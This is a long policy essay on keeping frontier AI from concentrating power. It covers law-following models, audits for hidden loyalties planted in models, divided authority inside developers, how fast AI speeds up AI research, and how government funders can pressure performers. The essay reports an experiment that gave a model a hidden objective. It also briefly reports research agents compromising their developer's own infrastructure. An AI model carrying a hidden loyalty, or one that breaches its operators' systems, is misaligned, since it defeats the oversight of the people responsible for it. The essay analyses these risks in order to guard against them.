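Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, explain why open weights alone would not be enough. An open model as good as the best closed ones would be dangerous, because nobody can enforce safeguards on it after release. A weaker one would be safer but would leave power concentrated. They conclude that society does not have to choose between safety and dispersed power, and that it lacks expertise outside the companies. Policymakers now have to ask developers how to regulate them.

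They propose a set of non-profit institutions that would do frontier research in the public interest. Trusted researchers could study the inner workings of private models under secure conditions, and under agreed standards developers would no longer decide who gets access, to what and for how long. They compare this to medicine, where companies invent drugs but regulators and outside scientists help judge them.

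Asawa and Gonzalez are academics whose field would receive some of the money. They also thank Konwinski for comments, so the two proposals are not independent. They admit that today's frontier developers began with similar aims and changed when they needed investors. Permanent public and philanthropic funding is meant to keep the proposed institutions from doing the same. It would make them less dependent on the companies, but a government that provided most of the funding could threaten to withdraw it.

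### Models that obey the law

Sharing gives other people the means to resist a faction. Cotra's second rule would instead deny the faction the AI's help in breaking the law, because the models would refuse to break it for anyone, including their developer. The developer would write this rule into its model spec, the document describing how its models should behave, and train them to follow it. Forethought's researchers would also ban models from helping anyone get around a developer's security or plant a hidden loyalty in a model, because planting one may be legal.

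The law gives a model little guidance in a constitutional crisis, when guidance matters most. A president and a legislature may each accuse the other of acting illegally, and the model would have to decide which to believe. Many steps towards a seizure of power, such as lobbying, are lawful on their own, so reviewers would have to study records of many conversations to see a pattern. One reader of Cotra's essay expected the executive to gain a great deal of control over AI companies, including the details of what their models are trained to value. A law-following model might then follow the president's reading of the law.

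Several independent groups could test whether a model follows the rule by trying to get it to help with a coup in many different situations. They would also have to account for versions the public never sees. Anthropic's system card mentions a version of Mythos without any safeguards, which the company used in testing. An insider with such a version would not have to bypass safeguards to get help breaking the law. Forethought's researchers suggest logging every use, requiring several people's permission, or not training these versions at all. For armies, where a single wrong answer could be catastrophic, they would wait until models are far more reliable.

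### Audits and divided authority

A model with a hidden loyalty might pass all these tests, so auditors need to examine how the developer made it. Forethought's researchers cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The team that could only query the model failed, and the teams with access to its training data succeeded. Ideally, independent auditors would have access to the training data and to records of every change to the code. If a company refused, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outsiders did a shallower one, but the staff would then be judging their employer.

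Dividing authority within the developer would make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. One team would write the model spec, a second would write the code that turns a spec into training data, a third would produce the data, and a fourth would train the model. Several people would review all the code. After training, staff would store a hash of the weights in several safe places, which would make any later tampering detectable but would not reveal a loyalty planted earlier.

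Senior executives are the main threat to such a system, because they can demand permissions or replace staff with AI. The researchers therefore want a strong independent board, and employees who keep some influence even when AI could do their jobs. Meta's board can now approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg controls the company and can replace its directors. The board's new power also covers only releases, and the scenario he calls most dangerous is one in which a developer never releases its model.

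| Remedy | Who could verify it | What might defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Selling every model used internally | An inspector with records of what the developer's computers run | High prices, or worse answers for customers |
| Models that obey the law | Several independent groups of testers | Versions without safeguards, or disputes about what the law is |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outside auditors with access to data and code | Auditing tools that share the loyalty |
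| Divided authority | The board, employees and a team that tries to plant a loyalty | An executive who can dismiss them |

### One trainer with many sellers

Some proposals would combine the safety of a single project with the openness of a market. In one version, a single body would do all the large-scale training and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks, and would be forbidden to do much else. More than five companies would adapt and sell its models. The body could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its models for political lobbying, and no other developer in the country or alliance could race it to train a larger model.

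This arrangement would deal well with exclusive access to finished products. It would protect less well against hidden loyalties, because a loyalty planted in the original model could survive in every seller's version. If the sellers held the weights, which rivals today do not share, they could help find it. But they would still lack the training data, and after a few years they might no longer employ anyone who could train a replacement. The central body would also need AI that does AI research, so it would be the first to have the capability most useful for getting further ahead.

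Forethought's researchers want outside checks on any single project. They prefer a partnership with companies to nationalisation, with oversight from legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries. No official could make major decisions alone. The Quebec Agreement of 1943, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on nuclear weapons, is a precedent for allied oversight. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an international version of the project. Allied oversight is harder for a president to abolish than a domestic committee, but it can also end, as it did when Congress passed a law in 1946 that cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain.

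In Forethought's paper on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson object that such a project would share access only as a matter of policy, whereas competition forces companies to share. The other checks would also be only policies, and the people in charge would have the strongest motive to change them.

The coup report, which both co-wrote, gives a partial answer. Some of the checks, such as contract terms and legislative oversight, are ones that no leader could remove alone. Others would be harder to attack if they barely slowed the work, because a leader could not blame them for delays. Even a check that a leader could remove could deter those who would seize power only if it were easy.

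Competition also depends on policy, since a government can approve a merger or order a company to stop selling. The June order led Anthropic to switch off its two models the same day, but other developers' models stayed on the market. If all development had been in a single project, the same order would have left no domestic alternative. Competitors also make rules harder to abandon quietly, because a company that still pays for audits has reason to complain about one that has stopped.

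## Whether rivals stay close enough to check the leader

A developer with outdated models can still complain when the leader drops its audits. But it would struggle to find a hidden loyalty that the leader had designed with much better AI, or to warn an army about software flaws that only the leader's models could find. Having many developers is therefore a check only while several are near the front. In June 2026, Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years. People disagree about whether a few months will remain a small gap.

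### How a short lead could become a large one

Cotra worries that a short lead could matter more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. A rival three months behind lacks three months' worth of improvements, and if research ran several times faster, it would lack several times as many. Cotra sees a good chance that a company with such a lead around the time AI matches human AI researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. The police and the army might then have to rely on that company's own AI for protection against the company.

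Figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, allow a rough calculation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If progress runs s times as fast as today, the leader's horizon is 2 to the power sL/3.6 times that of a rival L months behind. The table applies this to a three-month lead.

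| Pace of progress | What the rival lacks, in months of progress at today's pace | Leader's task length divided by the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 3 | 1.8 |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 3.2 |
| Three times as fast | 9 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as fast | 30 | 320 |

Suppose the rival's model can handle 27-hour tasks, about the limit for public models now. At today's pace, the leader's model could handle 48-hour tasks, which are 1.8 times as long. At ten times the pace and with the same lag between them, the leader's model could handle tasks of about 8,700 hours, more than four years of full-time work. To keep the ratio at 1.8, the rival could be no more than nine days behind.

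The doubling time is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and changed it by less than 10% each time. Still, a 10% error in the doubling time would put the last figure in the table anywhere from about 190 to 610. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affected both models equally would cancel out of the ratio.

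However, nobody knows how to convert the length of the tasks a model can do into a measure of power. A model that can do tasks 320 times as long is not 320 times as good at winning a war or persuading a legislature. Models are also weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

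The tenfold speed-up is also an assumption, and the table assumes it applies equally to both developers. If only the leader sped up, the gap would grow in calendar time as well. Suppose a leader three months ahead doubled its pace and its rival did not. After six months the leader would have made twelve months of progress and the rival six, so the gap would be nine months at today's pace.

### How close the developers are

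Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. The record score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI set new records in February, March and April 2026, and Anthropic took the record on 9 June. That was the only change of leader between January and early August, compared with four in the 16 months before January. Google led twice, and each time OpenAI overtook it within a month. In July, the best new models from OpenAI and Anthropic were within 1.5 points of the record, which is less than the margin of error.

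Google was much further back that summer. Its best score in July was still below one OpenAI had reached the previous December, so Cotra's "few months" understated Google's lag for part of the year, at least for released models. Google then caught up with a single release. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the end of September, 23 points above Google's previous model of the same class. A developer can evidently fall too far behind to be much of a check on the leader and then recover within months.

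The top-ranked developer changed more quickly in the autumn. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Google took the lead the next day, and Anthropic regained it within weeks. No developer led on every test. Of the nine tests in the October index, Anthropic led four, OpenAI two, and Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot one each.

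People who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them see even smaller differences. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese outlet's weekly summary of such votes, listed Google first with 1,527 points on 23 November, Meta's best model at 1,511, Anthropic's at 1,503 and the best Chinese model at 1,488. By the standard rating formula, voters would prefer Google's model to the Chinese one only about 56% of the time. But voters mostly judge answers they can assess themselves, so their votes may not reflect a gap on harder work.

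Open-weight models are further behind, and they lag most in hacking, where defenders most need good models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking. Developers' own tests can make the lag look smaller. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But on Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scored between the records OpenAI had set in February and March.

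### What public rankings leave out

Outsiders can rank only the models that developers let them test, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it. Unless a rival had a similar private model, the true gap between the leader and its rivals during those weeks was wider than any public index could show.

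Counting unreleased models also changes the estimated rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump at Mythos, but that the acceleration is hard to miss once its internal models are included. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI improving AI in a self-reinforcing loop.)

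A developer with more computing power can have an advantage over rivals whose models score the same, because it can run its model at higher effort and run more copies. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost three times the 8-point gap between Anthropic's best model and Google's on the same day.

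It is harder to establish how unequal developers are in this respect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the companies that run the largest data centres has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. These industry totals do not measure each developer's share, but a shortage favours developers that own data centres or signed contracts early.

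### How much AI already speeds up AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed a good deal about their use of AI in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 days for every day its researchers worked. But people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

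OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely with the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

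These figures measure how much work agents do, which can increase without models improving any faster. To assess the pace of improvement itself, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

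*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If instead Anthropic were accelerating and its rivals were not, that would matter more for the balance among developers. METR cannot tell from its data whether this is happening, because it had this kind of access only to Anthropic.

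AI models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training, so doubling the pace of progress takes more than making researchers twice as fast (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If each had contributed half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the pace of progress to double. For other plausible shares, Cotra estimates the required speedup at two to three times.

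Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so speeding up methods two to three times requires speeding up labour by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the required speed-up in labour to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

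In the same model, reaching the last row of the earlier table, where overall progress runs ten times as fast, would require methods to improve about 15 to 19 times as fast. This assumes that methods contributed between half and two-thirds of past progress. The required labour speed-up is the square of that, or roughly 210 to 360 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is far beyond anything METR observed, though the number of AI workers can grow much faster than the number of human ones.

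### Fast and slow takeoffs

Researchers disagree about what happens next. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also thinks the trend may lead to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, and quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that AI could lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of the year. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, which was too cautious.

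Tom Davidson (2026) takes a middle view in *Updates from METR report*, which divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour makes research more effective, and more effective research produces better models. METR's findings greatly strengthened the evidence for the first step. They also rule out the strongest bottleneck view, held by some economists, that extra labour helps little unless computing power grows faster too. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and some new methods may work only at larger scales of training. Davidson thinks it "could go either way".

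Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway loop. A three-month lead would then mean that the leader's AI could handle tasks about three to six times as long as its rivals' AI could. Rivals would be noticeably weaker but could probably still recognise much of what the leader was doing. They would be unlikely to manage this if progress were ten times as fast.

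### What holds developers together

One reason to expect rivals to stay close to the leader is that they can copy it. They can train on a released model's answers and learn from a successful product which ideas are worth trying. Anthropic evidently thinks that secrets would help competitors, since it said its redactions of METR's report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

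But copying takes time, and open-weight models lag the leading models by four months. Today that means the leading models can complete tasks about twice as long. If progress were ten times faster, the same lag would mean tasks about 2,200 times as long. Copying would have to speed up along with research to keep the gap from growing, and rivals couldn't train on the outputs of a model that its developer kept private.

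Staff who leave for rivals or start their own companies also take knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. In July 2026, a Thinking Machines model matched the score that GPT-5 had reached on Epoch's index eleven months earlier. So experienced people can bring a new company to within a year of the frontier, though not necessarily any closer. Departures will help rivals less if AI does most of the research, because fewer people will understand the methods well enough to take them elsewhere.

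Leaders can also have setbacks. On 20 July, after its agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. At today's rate of progress, if a developer lost two full weeks, the tasks its models could complete would be about 9% shorter than they would otherwise have been. If progress were ten times faster, they would be less than half as long. Fast progress therefore makes leads bigger but also easier to lose, which would make any developer reluctant to pause for safety.

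Limited computing power for experiments could also slow the leader. OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as AI removes other obstacles. But it would keep developers level only if they had similar amounts of computing power. If one had several times as much as the rest, the limit would preserve its lead.

### What could pull them apart

The leader's staff can use its best model in their research before anyone else has it. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink describes how early access and a large budget for running agents could reinforce each other. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. University scientists could not afford that even if they had the same model. Cotra's proposed rule that companies sell the models they use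 internally would remove the early access but not the difference in budgets.

Revenue could widen the gap further, because it pays for more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, if two companies started with equal revenue, one would have about three times the other's after a year. Todd adds that competition from open-weight models holds prices down, so even developers behind the frontier limit how much the leader can earn.

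### Signs of a widening gap

Public rankings would be slow to show that a leader was widening its lead with unreleased models. A better test would compare how much each developer's best internal model helps similar researchers. METR's *Notas de investigación* describes a small pilot of 30 November that could be adapted for this. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make the same piece of training code run faster. If participants were instead assigned to the leader's unreleased model or its rival's best model, the difference in their results would measure the leader's advantage in research.

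Auditors could also record how long each developer uses a model before releasing it, how much computing power it has for research, and how fast its internal models are improving. It would be a warning if either the delay before release or the pace of improvement increased at only one company. Researchers at Oxford and GovAI, an AI governance institute, have proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, according to a newsletter summary on daily.dev. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI.

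Outsiders would need such figures quickly. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt about this in an unpublished version of its report, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months after that date. In that time, a leader three months ahead could have extended its lead considerably.

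## Whether many performers under one funder are independent

A government could keep more developers near the frontier by funding them, much as DARPA funds its performers. If one company's leader gave a model a hidden loyalty, the other performers could expose it, and the government would probably be glad to know. Exposure would be harder if the faction were the executive branch running the programme, because the performers would have to act against their own funder.

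### The funder's levers

An agency can keep likely critics out by choosing other performers, and an organisation that loses a competition can seldom prove why. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes political choices of this kind in energy, most recently over a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

A funder's control over renewal works more slowly. Most research awards last a few years, and an agency can decline to extend one without breaking a promise. A laboratory that depends on the next award has a reason to avoid offending the agency long before the decision.

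The government can also end an award early. Almost every federal contract has a termination-for-convenience clause, which lets the government stop the work even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor recovers its costs and a profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest.

Classified work requires security clearances for people and buildings. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely examine an agency's reasons for refusing one. An agency could therefore remove a scientist it found difficult without changing the contract.

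Ownership of results determines what a performer can withhold. Federal agreements usually give the government a licence to use whatever it paid for. If the agency also has a copy of a model's weights, it can hire someone else to continue the work when a performer resigns in protest.

If a performer trains its models on the agency's computers, the agency can cut off its access within a day without ending the contract. The performer would keep its staff and legal rights but could not train a new model until it found other computers, which might take months during a shortage.

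The Defense Production Act also gives the president power over companies that take no federal money. It lets the government require companies to put defence orders first and to supply information, and pay them to expand production. The Biden administration used the act to make AI companies report the results of safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), and the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in 2026.

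Nobody knows how far the Defense Production Act reaches. A steel company can fill a defence order before its other orders, but an order to remove a model's safeguards would demand a different product. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that experts warn the government has never tested the act against frontier models. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

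Congress can restrain the president by letting the Defense Production Act expire, though a few provisions are permanent. Levin (2025) told a House committee that Congress had renewed the act dozens of times, sometimes with few or no changes. Recent renewals have been short. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January to September 2026, and by mid-September the expiry date had moved to December. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a longer renewal that would limit using the act to buy stakes in companies, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

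### What protects performers

A performer's best protection against pressure from its funder is income from other sources. A company that earns 5% of its revenue from an agency can afford to lose the contract, whereas a laboratory that earns 90% would have to dismiss most of its staff. Other income also makes a threat to cut funding less credible, because the agency knows the performer can refuse its demands. But it doesn't protect the performer against the Defense Production Act or the loss of security clearances.

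Contract law mostly offers compensation. Under the Tucker Act, a company with a large contract claim against the federal government goes to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to keep a contract going. A contractor can challenge a termination for convenience by proving bad faith, but judges presume that officials act in good faith, and contractors rarely prove otherwise.

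The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions is more useful. It bars the government from using a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that recipients adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use it to control what recipients said outside the programme. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the court extended protection against retaliation to independent contractors whose contracts the government could otherwise end at will. It left open whether the protection covers those only bidding for a contract.

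These cases would help a performer that published evidence of abuse more than one that refused to do the work. An agency that pays for a surveillance model can insist on getting one, and a performer that declines to build it has probably failed to do what it was paid to do. The doctrine also offers little help to an organisation the agency never chose.

Performers might be safer if several agencies paid them, because an official who disliked one laboratory could then cut only part of its budget. But the heads of most agencies answer to the same president, who can tell them all to stop paying.

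A performer has a stronger claim in court if Congress has named the recipient or purpose of the money in law. Law360's *1st Circ. Agrees Feds Can't Block Climate, Infrastructure Funds* reports that a federal appeals court backed an order to release money that Congress had approved for farming, infrastructure and climate projects, but the recipients had to sue to get it. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, while a lawsuit over it continued.

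### When one funder can silence everyone

The earlier estimate of an 83% chance that at least one of five rivals acts holds only if nothing can stop all five at once. A common funder might be able to stop them all, which would make it a source of common-cause failure.

Let c be the probability that the funder silences every performer, by threatening them or by cutting off their money or computers. If the funder does not, each of n performers acts with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one acts is then (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). The second factor is at most 1, so this chance is at most 1 − c, however many performers there are. The table uses p = 30%.

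| Performers | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 31% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 58% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 80% | 60% |

With c at 0.4, five performers give about the same chance of exposure as two organisations with no common funder. Doubling the number of performers to ten raises that chance from 50% to 58%, while halving c instead raises it to 67%.

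One developer outside the programme would help far more than another performer inside it. Adding a sixth performer raises the chance that at least one acts from 50% to 53%. Adding an outside developer that also has a 30% chance of acting raises it to 65%, because the funder cannot silence that developer and it might speak even when the other five cannot.

The value of c depends on who is guilty. If a performer's chief executive has planted a hidden loyalty, the agency has no reason to silence the other performers, so c is close to zero. If the president is using the programme against opponents, c could be much higher than 0.4. The same five performers might therefore be better at checking companies than at checking the executive branch.

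Fear can also lower p, each performer's chance of acting, even if the funder does nothing. If worry about renewals cut p from 30% to 10%, the chance that any of the five acted would fall to 25% when c is 0.4. The chance of joint refusal would fall by an even larger proportion.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

The United States has paid for two rival nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952. Until then, Los Alamos had designed every American nuclear weapon. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a competitor. Advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, opposed the idea. The commission agreed to create a second laboratory after the Air Force showed interest in sponsoring one of its own. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California. The commission funded both laboratories, and the University of California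 managed them.

Livermore's first two test devices, in 1953, produced only tiny explosions, and one left much of its test tower standing. But the laboratory was willing to try designs that Los Alamos considered too risky. At a Navy study in 1956, Teller promised a warhead small enough for a submarine's missile and powerful enough to be useful. Livermore delivered it in time for the first Polaris patrols in 1960, and Los Alamos had to improve its own small warheads to keep up.

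Competition also gave the government a second opinion. In the 1980s, Teller made optimistic claims to the Reagan administration about a Livermore project to build an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos physicists were among those who questioned the test data. The head of Livermore's weapons programme had tried to correct the claims in letters, but the laboratory's director blocked them. Since US nuclear testing ended in 1992, each laboratory has reviewed the other's work, which helps the government judge whether old warheads would still explode.

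The rivalry gave critics of nuclear policy little protection. In 1954 the commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Teller, a founder of the second laboratory, helped to remove him by testifying against him. The commission could more easily do without a critic because the second laboratory gave it another source of expertise.

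The laboratories sometimes took different political positions. In 1963, when the Senate considered a treaty banning most nuclear tests, Teller argued against it, while the director of Los Alamos supported it. In 1978 the two directors urged Jimmy Carter not to seek a complete ban on tests, and he retreated from the plan. But a ban would have ended much of the laboratories' work, so their resistance shows that performers can defend their budgets. It is weak evidence that they would defend the public against a president who offered them larger budgets.

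The lesson for AI is that two performers under one agency can find each other's technical mistakes. Neither laboratory had another customer for its main product or the legal right to sell it abroad. A frontier developer with millions of paying customers could refuse an agency much more easily.

### The university funding freezes of 2025

American universities looked more independent than the weapons laboratories. They had their own governing boards, tuition income and donors, and several agencies paid for their research. In 2025 the Trump administration tested that independence by cutting off research money and demanding changes in return for restoring it, mostly on the claim that the universities had tolerated antisemitism.

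The Trump administration's letter to Harvard of 11 April 2025 made demands that went well beyond antisemitism. The administration wanted an outside audit of the range of opinions in every department, changes to hiring and admissions that officials could monitor until at least 2028, and less power for some students and professors. Harvard refused three days later. Within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in grants, and it later sent termination letters for many of them.

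| University | Research money frozen or cut | Response in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | About $400 million | Accepted most of the demands, then agreed to pay $221 million |
| Brown | $510 million | Agreed to spend $50 million on workforce training |
| Cornell | More than $1 billion | Agreed to pay $30 million and spend as much on farm research |
| Northwestern | $790 million | Agreed to pay $75 million |
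| University of California, Los Angeles | $584 million | Did not sue, but researchers did and won orders restoring grants |
| Harvard | More than $2.6 billion | Sued and won |

Only one of these six universities went to court itself. The administration chose its targets and approached them one at a time, so one in six doesn't estimate how often a performer would resist. But the pattern fits the warning about joint refusal drawn from the model. The administration did not need every university to give in, since each settlement gave it some of what it wanted and showed the next university what settling would involve.

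Having several funders did not protect Harvard, because health, science, energy and defence agencies all cut its grants within weeks of each other. The government also attacked its right to enrol foreign students, a right unrelated to research contracts. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, told an appeals court that officials had looked for every point of contact with the university and cut each one.

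In September 2025 District Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard. She found that the cuts were illegal retaliation for the university's refusal, and that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). Her order restored more than $2.6 billion.

Harvard had waited almost five months for that ruling. It could wait that long because it had an endowment of about $53 billion and put $250 million of its own money into the affected research. A start-up with six months of cash might have closed before winning.

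The government appealed, and the dispute is now largely over which court should hear the case. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports the arguments of 5 October. The government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, said Harvard's rights came from its contracts, so only the Court of Federal Claims could order payment. He pointed to wording that let the government stop paying "for any policy reason", and suggested that even Harvard's use of lead paint might be reason enough. Clement replied that Harvard wanted protection from future retaliation, which the claims court cannot give.

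All three judges seemed doubtful of the government's case, and Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* gives the same impression. Judge Sandra Lynch observed that there had been no investigation or findings of indifference to antisemitism, although civil rights law has its own procedure for cutting off funds. But Velchik could cite an August 2025 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett that sent challenges to grant terminations to the claims court. If his argument succeeded on further appeal, performers might recover their money but be unable to prevent further cuts.

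Harvard faces other lawsuits too. In March 2026 the Justice Department accused it of violating civil rights law. A judge dismissed the case in August, and the government appealed.

The Harvard case shows that one rich performer can establish a legal limit that others can use. Staff can bring some of these challenges themselves when their employer will not. Harvard's chapter of a professors' association filed its own suit, which the court combined with the university's, and researchers brought the Los Angeles case. An AI programme would have more potential challengers than performers if its contracts let employees defend its independence in court.

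### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to double the productivity of science within a decade, is the closest thing to a distributed American programme in AI. Donald Trump began it with an executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission funds many organisations without merging them. It aims to use AI in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, so most of the performers are not building frontier models.

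Many kinds of organisation take part in the Genesis Mission. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (PYMNTS, *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*). The first year's awards went to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Companies appeared in more of the 278 awards announced in the summer than universities, national laboratories or non-profits did (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, 2026).

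The mission's direction is much more centralised than its work. The president's science adviser leads the mission, and the energy secretary may put a political appointee in charge of its daily operations. The order requires the secretary to combine the department's resources for the mission in one platform for computing, data and models, and to set the rules for vetting all its users. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million to begin building up the mission's AI, including that platform.

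The Department of Energy's standard terms give performers few defences. Its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) are drafts it offered to applicants, who could negotiate some of the details. Under one version, the department pays a performer only after accepting each milestone. It must not withhold acceptance unreasonably, and must explain any rejection and allow time to fix the problem.

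These protections matter less than they seem, because either side can end the agreement without cause on 30 days' notice. A department official then decides whether the performer gets anything for unfinished work. The performer can appeal a termination, but only to a senior official in the same department. It cannot appeal a security vetting decision, which the department can use to exclude a person or organisation from the project.

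The terms also give the government rights to the results. Performers own their inventions, but the government keeps a permanent licence to use them. One version of the terms gives it unlimited rights in all data that performers deliver, which could include a model's weights. Another lets performers keep their data and models confidential for some years, after which the government can use them for any purpose and let others do the same. For two years after a project ends, performers need permission to share unpublished results with foreign-controlled organisations, unless they release them freely to everyone.

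One clause does strengthen outside checks by barring performers from using secrecy agreements to stop staff from lawfully reporting fraud, abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public. Performers' secrecy rules must also leave staff free to communicate with Congress. An employee could therefore speak up when the organisation was afraid to. Reporting to the department's inspector general would be less safe than reporting to Congress, because a president can dismiss that official, as Trump did with about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

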